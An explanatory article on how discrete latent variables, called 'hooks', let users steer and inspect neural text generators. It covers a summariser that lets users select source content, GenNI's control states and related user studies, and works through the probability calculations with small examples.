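# Discrete latent variables as user controls for steering and inspecting neural text generation

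## How a text generator can contain a choice that users see and set

A neural text generator is a program that writes text using a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) are set by training on examples. Such generators include machine translation systems, document summarisers, programs that turn database entries into sentences, and the large language models behind today's chatbots. Users mostly control these programs by changing the input, running the program again and reading the output. To let users intervene inside the program, researchers in the late 2010s built generators in which an intermediate choice, such as which fact about a restaurant to describe, passes through an explicit variable with a few possible values. In *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues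 (2019) proposed showing that variable on screen, where users could read and change it.

Some notation makes the idea exact. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output text, which consists of the words $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$. The expression $p(y|x)$ stands for the probability of $y$ given $x$. Most neural generators compute it one word at a time:

$$p(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)$$

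Here $y_{1:t-1}$ means the words already written, and $\prod$ means that the factors are multiplied together. At each step the network turns the input and the words so far into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then turns the vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program uses those probabilities to pick one word, appends it and repeats the process. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) calls this kind of word-by-word model "incredibly effective" and warns that adding more variables requires a very good reason, because they complicate both training and later calculation.

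### Why the vectors do not show a decision

One such reason is that word-by-word generation has no separate step for making a decision. The Decoder's *Meta's Free Transformer introduces a new approach to LLM decision-making* retells an example from François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, about a program that writes film reviews. A standard Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, does not fix at the start whether the review will be favourable, and the verdict emerges as it generates the words.

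Someone who stops the program halfway and inspects it finds only vectors. The Salesforce language model in *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) has 1.63 billion parameters and carries a vector of 1,280 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) through 48 successive layers. If the review is going to be hostile, these vectors may already encode the hostility. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about image generators. The program computes the picture from its internal representation, so the representation must contain whatever the picture shows, but how it encodes this information is an open question. In the first layer of one network examined in the paper, almost no single number corresponded to any kind of object.

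Two obstacles can keep users from seeing and setting a decision in a text generator. The decision may be unreadable because it is spread over hundreds of numbers that also encode grammar and topic. Or it may not exist yet, because both continuations are still possible and the next few random draws will determine which one appears.

### Adding a latent variable

A latent variable, written $z$, is a quantity inside the model that does not appear in the training text and must be inferred. It is discrete if it takes one of a finite set of values, like a switch or a label, and continuous if it is a vector of real numbers. In Kim and colleagues' intuitive description, a discrete $z$ sorts texts into clusters, while a continuous $z$ gives each text a position in a low-dimensional space. They also discuss structured variables, which combine several linked choices, such as a grammatical tag for every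 word of a sentence.

With a discrete $z$ the generator splits into two factors:

$$p(y|x) = \sum_{z} p(z|x)\; p(y|x,z)$$

The first factor is the probability of each choice, and the second is the probability of the text given that choice. The sum over all values of $z$ includes every choice that could produce the text.

Suppose $x$ is a database entry for a restaurant, and every description is mainly about either price or location. (Kim and colleagues mention restaurant descriptions as one application of a "mixture of experts", a model in which each value of $z$ selects a different sub-generator. The numbers that follow are made up, and far larger than the probabilities of real sentences.) Before any text exists, the model gives price a probability of 0.3 and location 0.7. This is the prior, $p(z|x)$. Now take one particular sentence about the restaurant. Under the price setting the generator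 would produce it with probability 0.4, under the location setting with probability 0.05. Its total probability is

$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.035 = 0.155.$$

A reader who has only the finished sentence can ask which setting it came from. Bayes's rule answers with price's share of the total:

$$p(\text{price} \mid x, y) = \frac{0.12}{0.155} \approx 0.77$$

This is the posterior, the distribution of $z$ given the output. The odds of price to location were 3 to 7 before the sentence was seen. The sentence is eight times as probable under price as under location, so the odds become 24 to 7.

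The same model can therefore generate text from a choice (forward inference) and recover the choice from a text (backward inference). A user can also override the prior by setting $z$ to price, which raises the probability of this sentence from 0.155 to 0.4.

Backward inference takes little computation here because there are only two values to try. As Kim and colleagues explain, a discrete $z$ with $K$ values requires $K$ passes of the generator over the text, which is practical when $K$ is small. With a continuous $z$, the sum over values becomes an integral, which usually cannot be computed exactly for neural generators.

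### Hooks

Kim and colleagues list six reasons to use a latent variable $z$. Two concern users, because $z$ makes a model more interpretable and lets people control what it generates. The other four concern missing labels, hidden structure, data with several distinct modes, and a better fit.

Many latent variables serve only those other purposes. *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* (2018) compresses a translation into a shorter sequence of discrete codes. One network predicts the codes from the source sentence, and another produces all the words in parallel from the codes and the source. The codes are meant to speed up decoding, and users never see them. In *The Free Transformer* (2025), Fleuret conditions a Transformer on latent variables that it learns without labels, and reports substantial improvements on downstream tasks. This solves the film-review problem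 in one sense, since the model can now make a choice before it writes, but it does not by itself give users a named control.

Gehrmann and colleagues wanted such a control, and "hook" is their word for it: a latent variable that the interface exposes, so that users can read its value and set it. They write the decomposition for one word at a time:

$$p(y_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}, x) = \sum_{z} p(y_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}, x, z)\; p(z \mid y_{1:t}, x)$$

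The hook network computes $p(z \mid y_{1:t}, x)$, and the prediction network predicts the next word given $z$. This agrees with the restaurant calculation, where, if one topic governs the whole description, the weight on price is 0.3 before the first word and changes with every word until it reaches 0.77 at the end of the sentence.

They illustrate the idea with a railway junction. A model without a hook may correctly predict a train's destination without showing which track it will take. Someone who sees the train at its destination can't tell which track it took either. A lever with two positions, left and right, shows the route both before the train leaves and after it arrives.

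The railway picture slightly overstates what the equation guarantees. A lever physically forces the train onto one track, whereas the equation requires only that the prediction network receive $z$ among its inputs, and $z$ may make no difference to the output. Backward inference is also less certain than the picture suggests. One can look up the value of $z$ if the program drew and stored it, but if a person wrote or edited the text, backward inference can return only a probability, like the 0.77 above.

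### Three levels of interface

Gehrmann and colleagues propose the hook as part of a wider approach called collaborative semantic inference, in which specialists in machine learning, visualisation and interaction design develop a model and its interface together. They also sort existing tools by how tightly the interface and the model are connected.

In passive observation, the loosest level, the user looks at static information, such as plots of a model's training progress or a heat map that marks which region of a photograph mattered for one word of its caption. In interactive observation, the user can try changes. For example, Seq2Seq-Vis, an earlier tool from some of the same researchers, lets people change a translation model's input and constrain its output to find the component responsible for an error. Information still travels only from input to output.

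Interactive collaboration also lets the user guide an intermediate choice so that the model produces something it would not have reached alone, or edit the output and see which intermediate choice would have led there. When Gehrmann and colleagues tabulated the field, the only example they found at this level for people who want to shape single decisions was GANPaint, an image editor.

They also distinguish three kinds of user: architects, who design new models; trainers, who apply known designs to a task; and end-users, who may not know how the model works. Hooks are mainly for end-users, so their values need everyday meanings.

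An end-user can use $z$ to steer the text, trace it, or ask what-if questions about it. In the restaurant example, an owner who wants customers to read about the location can steer the text by setting $z$ to location and generating. An editor who doubts a description can trace it by checking which topic the model had selected. Someone who wonders how the text would change under the other topic can keep $x$ fixed, switch $z$ and compare the results. This what-if question is an intervention if the program simply generates afresh, and a counterfactual if it also holds the random draws fixed. Gehrmann and colleagues also use "what-if" for the reverse question of which internal choices would have led to a given output.

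Controls that users can see and set are not worth building for every task. The paper excludes face recognition for unlocking a phone, because the user and model produce nothing together, and the processing of massive data, because no person can supervise each item.

### Codes, prompts and probes

Several more familiar devices resemble hooks but lack some part of one. The closest is the attribute code, a label that the user supplies along with the input. In the standard example, CTRL, Keskar and colleagues put a control code $c$ in front of each training text, usually one that names its source, and trained the model to compute $p(y|c)$. The code visibly changes the output. After the opening words "A knife", the model continues with a scream and a spider under the code for horror stories, and with a satisfied customer's four-point rating under the code for product reviews.

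For a user who wants to steer, CTRL's code is as good as a hook. But CTRL always receives its code from outside and has no hook network to pick one, so when the user has no preference, there is no model choice to inspect. Keskar and colleagues do use the model in the backward direction, to find which part of the training data is most likely given a text. This amounts to the restaurant calculation with codes in place of topics. Adding a network that predicts the code from an input, and showing users its prediction, would give CTRL something very close to a hook.

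Prompts differ more from discrete latent variables. A prompt is text that the user writes for the model to continue or follow, and Keskar and colleagues regarded it in 2019 as only "a rough guide or starting point". Models now follow written instructions far better, but a prompt is still part of $x$, and the number of possible prompts is unlimited. There is therefore no short list of alternatives to show the user, and no practical way to sum over all prompts and work out which one a given text came from.

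Probes and heat maps only let researchers observe a model. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the topic, from the model's internal vectors. It may predict the topic accurately from information that has no effect on the output. Bau and colleagues likewise warn that a single unit in an image generator may correlate highly with an object without causing it to appear. Even when the property does affect the output, the probe provides no way to change it.

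### Two borderline cases

Gehrmann and colleagues name two existing systems as examples of their idea, and neither fits the definition cleanly.

The first is gender in Google Translate. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translation into English often has to add a gender that the source leaves open. The system used to translate the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as masculine and "he/she is a nurse" as feminine. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes the fix. A classifier detects whether a query leaves gender open, as roughly 10% of Turkish queries do. If it does, the translation model produces a masculine and a feminine version, using an extra token at the start of the input to set the gender. The system shows both versions only if a final check finds that they differ only in gender.

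Gehrmann and colleagues describe this as treating gender as a hook, and call the system "semi-collaborative". Going by the mechanism, gender is an attribute code, because Google's engineers sorted the training data by gendered words and added the token themselves. The classifier predicts whether there is a choice of gender to make, not which gender the translation model would produce. Without a token, the model gives its default translation, and any gender in it comes from ordinary word-by-word generation, with no variable to inspect.

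The token was a readable, working control, but changing it often changed other wording in the translation too. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that the token method therefore failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible queries. Google replaced it with a rewriter, a second model that takes the finished translation and changes only the gender. This moved the choice outside the generator. By Google's own measurements, the rewriter delivers the requested gender 99% of the time, and the reduction in unprompted gender choices for Turkish rose from 60% to 95%.

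The second case, GANPaint, comes from Bau and colleagues' work on generative adversarial networks. These are image generators trained against a second network that distinguishes their pictures from real ones. The project page, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, describes the tool as "a semantic paintbrush" that switches certain units on or off when the user gestures over the picture, making a tree or a door appear or vanish.

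Bau and colleagues found these units after training. They first looked for units whose activity coincided with the area an object occupied in the picture. Then they forced sets of units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. Switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms, but only shrank tables and chairs. Activating door units added doors to buildings, particularly where there was already a window or brickwork, but never to the sky or a tree. They write that a door the user requests in one layer "can be vetoed later".

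That evidence is stronger than a probe can give, because it comes from changing the units and watching the result. The units are also inside the model, unlike Google's token. But they hold continuous values, nobody designed them as choices, and no hook network assigns a probability to "door" and "no door", so there is no posterior to trace back through. Many of the units also lack an agreed meaning. When people labelled the 512 units of a layer in a living-room model, at least half of the labels agreed on one word for only 201 of them. Still, GANPaint shows that a user can steer a generator through its internals even where the designers built in no hook.

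### Four conditions for a useful hook

Gehrmann and colleagues ask that a hook be derived transparently, that non-experts be able to understand it, that it match the way users already think about the task, and that the interface make it easy to handle. These requirements concern what the user sees. The two borderline cases suggest that the generator has to meet some requirements too. Under both sets of requirements, a hook is useful if users can read it, the generator uses it, its meaning stays stable, and users can set it without damaging the text.

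A variable is readable if a user knows what each value stands for. The codes in *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* are discrete and affect the translation, but a user who swapped one code for another would not know what to expect. Readability also depends on how much information the variable carries. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017), which presents an early system that produces all the words of a translation at once, calls for a latent variable that is easy to infer from a pair of sentences but not so informative that generating the text becomes trivial. The system's variable gives the number of output words that each source word produces but not their order, because the two together would leave almost nothing for the generator to determine. The aim was to make training easier, but the same limit on information helps readability, because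 a $z$ that fixes nearly everything about the text is about as hard to read as the text.

The second condition, implicit in the railway lever comparison, is that setting $z$ changes the text. If the sentence in the restaurant example had probability 0.155 under both price and location, its total probability would still be 0.155, so a test of how well the model predicts text would show no difference. But setting $z$ would have no effect, and the posterior for price would stay at its prior of 0.3. Training can produce this state, which researchers call posterior collapse. Milder versions are harder to spot. The prediction network also receives $x$ and all the earlier words, and if these already reveal the topic, that information can reach the output without passing through $z$. The interface then displays a choice that had little to do with the text, which is arguably worse than displaying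 none.

A value may also fail to keep a stable meaning. If the two topics are numbered value 1 and value 2, swapping the numbers throughout the model leaves the probability of every text unchanged, so learning from text alone gives no reason for value 1 to mean price. The two may therefore trade places when the model is retrained. A subtler failure is a value that means price for cafés and something like formality for hotels. A user who tries it on three cafés will wrongly expect it to control price for hotels too.

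The user must also be able to set the variable without spoiling the text. If the database entry contains no price, a good hook network gives the price topic a probability near zero, and for the same reason the prediction network has seen hardly any examples of that combination in training. A user who selects price anyway may get an invented figure. Google's token does milder damage, changing wording that the user never asked to change, and in the example of the door in the sky, the model undoes the setting. Intervention can also improve the output. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units that produced visual flaws, people judged the new pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time.

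A system can meet some of these conditions and miss others. Google's gender token was readable and stable, and the translations depended on it, but it failed the last condition. Meeting one condition is therefore little evidence of meeting the rest. If a user changes a setting in a demonstration and the text changes as hoped, that is mainly evidence that the system meets the second condition on that input.

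Hooks also have drawbacks, even when they work. Gehrmann and colleagues expect that each additional latent variable makes training harder and may lower the quality of the output, and that too many controls would overwhelm the user. They leave open how many hooks are worth having. Their own demonstration uses a single hook in a summariser that lets users mark the passages the summary may draw on.

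## A summariser that lets users select the source content

CSI:Summarization, a 2019 demonstration by Gehrmann and colleagues, writes short summaries of news articles together with a user. Its hook is a binary tag for each word of the article, and the program may copy a word into the summary only if its tag is 1. The interface highlights the user's selection in blue, and users change it by clicking on words or whole sentences.

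### How a summariser copies words

Like most neural summarisers of its time, the program has an encoder, which turns each word of the article into a vector, and a decoder, which writes the summary word by word. Before writing each word, the decoder computes an attention distribution, which assigns every word in the article a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Gehrmann and colleagues loosely interpret a word with a large weight as the current focus of the generation.

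Attention also gives the program a way to copy. At step $j$ there are two routes to the next word, and a binary switch $s_j$ stands for the choice between them: copy a word from the article ($s_j = 1$) or generate one from a fixed vocabulary ($s_j = 0$). The program adds up the probabilities from both routes:

$$p(y_j \mid y_{1:j-1}, x) = p(s_j{=}1 \mid y_{1:j-1}, x)\; p_{\text{copy}}(y_j) + p(s_j{=}0 \mid y_{1:j-1}, x)\; p_{\text{gen}}(y_j)$$

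The copy probability of a word is the total attention on all the places where it occurs in the article. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the program gives copying a probability of 0.8. The word "water" occurs twice in the article, with attention 0.3 in the second sentence and 0.2 in the tenth, and the vocabulary route gives it 0.1. The probability that the next word is "water" is then

$$0.8 \times (0.3 + 0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42.$$

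The switch is a discrete latent variable because the training summaries do not record which words their writers copied, so training sums over both settings. It would make a poor hook, though, because it governs one word at a time, and few users have a view on whether a particular word should be copied. Gehrmann and colleagues point to studies of human summarising, in which people typically decide first what matters in a document and then paraphrase it. A hook for that first decision has to cover the whole article before the model starts writing.

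### The content selector

The component that makes this decision comes from an earlier paper, *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, 2018), which aimed to stop summarisers from copying whole sentences. In the paper's baseline model, more than half of the copied words were in copied runs of over ten words, compared with 10% in summaries written by people. For example, when summarising an article about Angela Merkel's Easter holiday, the baseline copies a long sentence that includes her husband's name and profession, "chemistry professor joachim sauer". With the selector in place, the program can't copy that phrase, and the summary mentions only "her husband".

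Training a selector required articles with the important words marked, and no such collection existed, so they made the labels automatically by comparing each article with its published summary. A word gets the label 1 if it belongs to the longest run of words that also appears in the summary, provided the same run does not occur earlier in the article. All other words get 0. This method needs no human annotation, but it only counts words as important if the summary reuses them verbatim. If the summary's writer completely rephrased a key sentence, all the words in that sentence get 0.

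The selector itself is a small network that reads the article in both directions and gives each word $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being selected. It finds over 60% of the words labelled 1, and over half of the words it picks carry that label. The summariser then applies a hard mask to its copy attention. Writing $a_j^i$ for the attention on word $i$ at step $j$,

$$\tilde a_j^i = \begin{cases} a_j^i & \text{if } q_i > \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

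after which it rescales the result into a proper probability distribution. The threshold $\epsilon$ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so the mask removes only words that the selector considers quite unlikely.

In the example, suppose the mask covers the second sentence, and that "water" is the only word there with any attention on it. The remaining attention adds up to 0.7, so the occurrence in the tenth sentence rises from 0.2 to about 0.29, and the probability of "water" falls from 0.42 to about 0.25. If the mask covers both occurrences, 0.02 remains, all of it from the vocabulary route. (The paper also multiplies the surviving attention by a tuned constant, which this calculation leaves out.)

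Gehrmann, Deng and Rush tested the method on two standard collections of news articles. One contains CNN and Daily Mail stories, whose summaries are the bullet points from the websites, and the other contains *New York Times* stories with summaries written by library scientists. They scored the output with ROUGE, which measures overlap with the human summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. The baseline in both comparisons is the same type of copying summariser with a penalty against repetition.

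| Articles | Summariser | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | without selector | 39.12 | 17.35 | 36.12 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | with selector | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 |
| *New York Times* | without selector | 45.13 | 30.13 | 39.67 |
| *New York Times* | with selector | 47.38 | 31.23 | 41.81 |

The gain of about two ROUGE points on both collections was substantial for the time. It comes mostly from copying fewer wrong words, as the share of copied words that also appear in the human summary rose from 50.0% to 52.8%. The selector did not make the program better at paraphrasing. Words that do not occur in the article made up 2.2% of the baseline's summaries and 0.5% of those written with the selector, compared with 14.8% of human summaries. ROUGE also does not measure whether a summary is true.

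The more interesting result for a future hook is that building the selection into the summariser's training failed. The researchers tried several ways of doing this, including training the summariser with a soft version of the mask. All of them scored below the plain baseline on ROUGE-1, with scores between 37.67 and 38.45. The version that worked trains the summariser and the selector separately and combines them only when generating a summary.

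One clear benefit of the separation is that the selector can be replaced on its own. A summariser trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories scored 25.63 on ROUGE-1 when tested on *New York Times* stories. Adding a selector trained on just 1,000 *Times* sentences raised the score to 30.62, and one trained on 100,000 sentences raised it to 33.11.

### From selector to hook

Gehrmann and colleagues turned this selector into the hook network of their 2019 prototype. It computes $p(t|x)$, where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the binary tags, and the summariser serves as the prediction network, $p(y_j \mid x, y_{1:j-1}, t)$. When a user deselects a sentence, the interface sets the prior probability that a tag is 1 to zero for every word in that sentence. By Bayes's rule, the posterior probability is then also zero whatever the evidence, so the hook network can't mark those words as important and the summariser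 can't copy them.

Selecting a sentence does not force the program to use it. Selection only makes the sentence available, and the hook network still determines whether its words are copied. Users can therefore exclude content outright, but they can request content only indirectly, by narrowing the selection until little else is left.

The summariser can never copy a deselected word, because the mask sets the attention on that word to zero. This is a fixed calculation that the summariser cannot learn to ignore, so posterior collapse is impossible on the copying route. Deselected content can still affect the summary in two ways. The encoder reads the full article, including the deselected parts, and the vocabulary route can still produce a deselected word, as it did with probability 0.02 in the example. Encoding only the selected content would prevent the first but hurt performance, which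 dropped drastically when Gehrmann, Deng and Rush trained summarisers that way.

A user who deselects a paragraph about a scandal knows that the program will not copy from that paragraph. The summary may still mention the scandal, so the user has to read it to check.

The prototype's "single hook" is also larger than the phrase suggests. An article of 400 words has $2^{400}$ possible settings of the tags, a number with 121 digits. The backward calculation for the restaurant, which tried both topics in turn, is hopeless here. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to estimate $p(t|x,y)$, the probability that each source word contributed to a given summary. For source word $x_i$ it computes attention weights $a_k$ over the $m$ words of the summary, forms their weighted average, and combines this with the vector for $x_i$:

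$$c_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\, y_k, \qquad p(t_i \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 [x_i, c_i] + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_k$ are the word vectors, $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned parameters, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The network needs nothing from the summariser except the finished text, so it works equally well on sentences that the user wrote. However, it estimates which source words a summary reflects rather than recording which words the summariser copied.

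### Anna summarises an article about water on Mars

The paper demonstrates the interface through an invented user, Anna, who wants to summarise a CNN article about evidence of an ancient ocean on Mars. She reads the article, selects all of it, and asks for three sentences. The program writes them, and the backward network underlines in red the parts of the article they cover. Grey ribbons show the attention, linking each summary sentence to the source sentences it drew on. Anna sees from the ribbons that the article's second sentence became two summary sentences, one about primitive water reservoirs and one about early oceans.

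She likes the focus but wants more detail, so she clicks "match", which restricts the blue selection to the passages underlined in red, and requests a fourth sentence. She dislikes the result, which is about water loss over billions of years, so she deletes it, looks up which source sentence influenced it most, deselects that one and tries again. This time the program writes about water in the polar ice caps, and she keeps the sentence.

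Next she types "the water is ..." and the program completes the sentence, saying that the water "is very likely wet for a longer period of time" than scientists had thought. Anna changes "is" to "was", and when she leaves the editing mode, the red marks update to show what the corrected sentence covers. For her last sentence, she picks a passage about the depth of the ocean that has no red marks yet. The program reproduces it almost word for word but replaces the closing "said villanueva" with "nasa scientists say". Anna cuts a repeated phrase and checks the coverage once more. The finished summary has six sentences.

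In this session, the hook lets Anna do two things she could not do with a summariser that has only an input box. She can stop a topic from coming back by deselecting its source, which is more precise than asking for another draft and hoping it omits the topic. She can also use the red marks to find parts of the article that her summary has missed.

The tags control only where the summary's words may come from, so they don't prevent a sentence that calls water wet. In the scenario, Anna finds that sentence acceptable apart from its tense. The summary also replaces Villanueva with "nasa scientists", words that don't come from the sentence she had just picked. They may have come from another selected passage, from the vocabulary, or from the influence of the earlier summary sentences, which the decoder takes as input.

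### What the designers learned

Several features of the interface are second attempts. The first backward network had good accuracy on its own test but showed nothing useful on screen, and the marks matched what people expected only after the team trained a different, much better model. Any hook can be hard to read despite a good score, because the score is averaged over many words and the marks on a single article can still be too noisy to help the reader.

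The team began with separate views for the user's selection, the model's selection and the overlap of the two. In internal tests, people wanted everything in one place, so the team combined the views using blue highlights and red underlines. For long articles, the interface groups words into sentences and shows each sentence as a small box that stays visible when the text scrolls out of sight. Without this grouping, the attention links between individual words are too tangled to read.

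Early versions let users request a summary of any length, but long requests produced poor text. The team's model specialists explained that the training data rarely contained summaries of more than three sentences. This is an example of the fourth condition, in which a setting that was rare in training damages the text. The prototype now starts with a short draft and adds one sentence at a time, which also turned out to give users more control than trying to change a long draft.

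Operations that could change the summary run only when the user presses a button, while the red marks, which change nothing, update automatically. The designers took this arrangement from earlier research on writing assistants, in which people had found it the least intrusive.

Model builders and interface builders had to negotiate each of these choices, and the result fits one task. Gehrmann and colleagues consider the effort worthwhile for software that stays in use for years, and they expect a team to apply much of its experience to the next project. They also warn that showing users what the model marks as important could draw them towards the model's biases, a risk that better design may not remove.

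### Evidence from users

The 2019 paper bases its claims about users on Anna's scenario and the internal tests. It contains no experiment in which people outside the team wrote summaries with and without the hook. Gehrmann and colleagues call for better ways to evaluate such interfaces and consider efficiency and accuracy insufficient measures.

*GenNI* (Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues, 2021) is a successor that generates text from tables. In *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) interviewed people about several kinds of assistance. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) lets users explore alternative continuations from a language model. Of these interfaces, only GenNI is based on a latent variable.

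| Interface | What the user can set | Latent variable exposed | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI:Summarization | source words that the summary may copy | yes, one tag per source word | internal tests |
| GenNI | permitted sequences of control states | yes, one state per output word | a model architect, in two use cases |
| Prototypes by Cheng and colleagues | length, style, highlighted source text, edits | no, the researchers wrote the outputs | 16 interviewees |
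| generAItor | choice among candidate words, edits | no, only candidate outputs and their probabilities | 6 non-experts and 4 computational linguists |

### GenNI: patterns of control states

GenNI is the closest relative of the 2019 prototype, and its model follows the definition of a discrete latent variable more strictly. For each output word the model first draws a control state $z_t$ from about twenty possible values, which the interface shows as colours or letters, and then draws the word:

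$$z_t \sim p(z_t \mid x, z_{1:t-1}, y_{1:t-1}), \qquad y_t \sim p(y_t \mid x, z_{1:t}, y_{1:t-1})$$

Unlike the summariser, the prediction network receives the state as an input throughout its training. The states also have no names. Training groups words into clusters, weakly guided by the fields of the table, and users must work out afterwards what each cluster means. In GenNI, the model can write freely, write under a constraint on the states, or infer the most plausible states for a sentence the user has written.

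The paper's example user is Alice, who is building a chatbot that describes restaurants and wants every description to mention only the cuisine and the type of establishment. By default, the model also includes the location. Alice types the sentence she wants, "the phoenix is a french pub .", and GenNI infers the states F F J K E C T, one for each word and one for the full stop. She makes this state sequence a constraint and asks the system to forecast, meaning it generates descriptions of other restaurants under the same constraint.

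One of the forecasts is wrong because the constraint requires two name states and a cuisine state, but the restaurant Strada has a one-word name and no cuisine in its table entry. The model therefore writes "strada" twice and makes up a cuisine. Alice changes the constraint to F(FJKE|JK)CT, which allows either the original pattern or a shorter one without the second name word and the cuisine, and the next forecast is correct.

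The fourth condition predicts this failure, which happens because the hook works. A model unaffected by its control states would have written a harmless sentence about Strada. GenNI shows the user many outputs at once, so that a constraint built on one restaurant is tested on different restaurants before anyone relies on it. The forecast catches only the problems that appear with the sampled restaurants, and Strobelt and colleagues let the user add rules later if a problem turns up in production.

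A model architect then tried the tool on two tasks. In the first, a model wrote dates in eight formats, and its states had formed sensible clusters, with one for years, one for months, and separate ones for the two ways of writing days. The architect could fix a format by constraining the states, and also found a bug in the model's implementation. In the second task, restaurant descriptions had to mention both the location and whether the place welcomed families. The architect looked up which states the model used for the two location fields, then typed "it is family friendly ." and "it is not family friendly ." to compare their states. The only difference was one state for "not", which the architect made optional in the constraint. The output was correct for restaurants with either value, and one description used the wording "kid friendly", which the architect had never typed.

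In these cases, an expert who knows the model can read the states and set them effectively on small, regular tasks. Strobelt and colleagues also designed the tool for "technical editors", but nobody recruited any to test whether they could do the same. Users have to write patterns such as F(FJKE|JK)CT, which is close to programming.

Spinner and colleagues object that users of GenNI must know beforehand how they want to control the output, because they cannot adapt a state while the model is writing. This fairly describes the finished constraints. But during the design phase, GenNI has a view where the user can follow the model's search step by step and override its choice of state, so the objection applies more to people who later use the chatbot than to those building the constraints.

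### What sixteen people wanted from a summariser

Cheng and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI-assisted writing and sorted the systems by what the user does: guide the model's output, choose among outputs, edit a finished draft, edit while the model keeps updating the text, or write with suggestions from the model. CSI:Summarization and GenNI both fall under guiding. So do systems that take keywords or a written prompt, because the classification does not consider how a system works internally.

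They then built a simple prototype for each kind of interaction and recruited 16 people in the United States through the freelancing website Upwork. Each participant first spent about an hour summarising six texts alone (two Reddit posts, two news articles and two government bills). In a 90-minute interview, they then tried all five prototypes, in random order, on a news article they already knew. Instead of running a model, the researchers had written the summaries in advance or, in one case, played the AI by typing suggestions into a shared document, a technique known as Wizard of Oz.

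The guiding prototype most resembles the 2019 interface because it let people highlight passages for the summary to include. It also had sliders for length and style. Participants found it efficient, and most liked the control. One praised being able to highlight the parts they thought important. Another felt that the prototype "doesn't have as much control as it seems", because they could not change the final text. CSI:Summarization lets users edit the final text, and Cheng and colleagues recommend this for every kind of interface.

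Other remarks also support choices made in 2019. Participants disliked suggestions that appeared while they were still thinking, and one preferred a button because it left the timing to the user. Several worried that a small edit would make the program rewrite everything after it. Of those who commented on the draft-editing prototype, one wanted to see which parts of the article the summary emphasised, and another wanted a measure of how much of the summary matched the original. The red underlines in CSI:Summarization show roughly what the first person asked for, though nobody in the study had been shown them.

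Participants felt that they understood the guiding prototype reasonably well and could therefore trust it, partly because they could play with the settings. But the prototype only showed summaries that the researchers had prepared, so there was no mechanism to understand. People can evidently feel they understand a system because they can move a slider, even if the slider isn't connected to anything. Users' confidence in a hook is therefore no evidence for the second condition, that the generator really uses the variable.

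The study used prewritten outputs, so it did not test how often a real hook would fail or how people would cope when it did. The paper presents it as a first exploration of needs, based on short sessions, and makes no claim about which interaction is best.

### Choosing among the model's words

generAItor uses a real model and lets users work directly with its possible outputs. It displays the tree created by beam search, a common procedure for finding probable sentences. Beam search extends each of a fixed number of partial sentences by one word, keeps the most probable results and repeats. Each branch of the tree shows a possible continuation and its probability. Users can follow a branch, edit a word or retrain the model on a version they prefer.

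Every node of the tree is a piece of the text, not a latent variable, so choosing a branch means choosing the next word. In the film-review example, the tree might usefully show that "wonderful" and "dreadful" are equally probable after "The film was", but it would have no setting that kept the review hostile through the following paragraphs.

Spinner and colleagues ran two small studies. In one, six people without expertise in language models wrote a text with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in sessions of 15 to 25 minutes. In the other, four computational linguists spent 35 to 55 minutes examining how a model with 3 billion parameters handled negation and whether it showed bias. All ten found the tool easy or intuitive to use. The tree helped the writers spot repetitions, and the alternative branches gave them ideas, but they complained about the manual effort and suggested working with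 whole sentences instead of single tokens. One writer said that the model was "working against him" when he tried to steer it. One linguist pointed out that the tree misleads when many words have similar low probabilities, because it shows the top few and leaves out others that are nearly as likely.

The complaints about effort suggest that single words are too small a unit for steering. Strobelt and colleagues assumed this when they gave GenNI control states, and Gehrmann and colleagues encountered the problem when they grouped words into sentences. But the study had no comparison group and no participant tried a coarser control, so it is still a guess that one would help. Whole-sentence branches might serve these users just as well as a latent variable.

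### Hooks against prompts

The obvious alternative to a hook has changed since 2019. Back then, Anna could write the summary herself or accept what the program produced. Today she could paste the article into a chatbot and ask for a summary that leaves out the water loss and says more about the ice caps. A hook is worth building only if it works better than the chatbot on some measure that matters to her, such as time, missed content or unwanted content.

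None of the evaluations above makes this comparison. Cheng and colleagues did not test a prompt, Spinner and colleagues did not test an alternative to their tree, and the GenNI cases compare constrained with unconstrained output from the same model.

Interfaces can also combine the two approaches. *Interaction-Augmented Instruction* (2025) describes written prompts as intuitive but possibly ambiguous or incomplete. It proposes a framework in which a program merges the prompt with information from the user's other actions and sends the combined instruction to the model. In such a system, Anna could highlight three sentences and type "summarise these for a child", perhaps on a screen much like the one from 2019.

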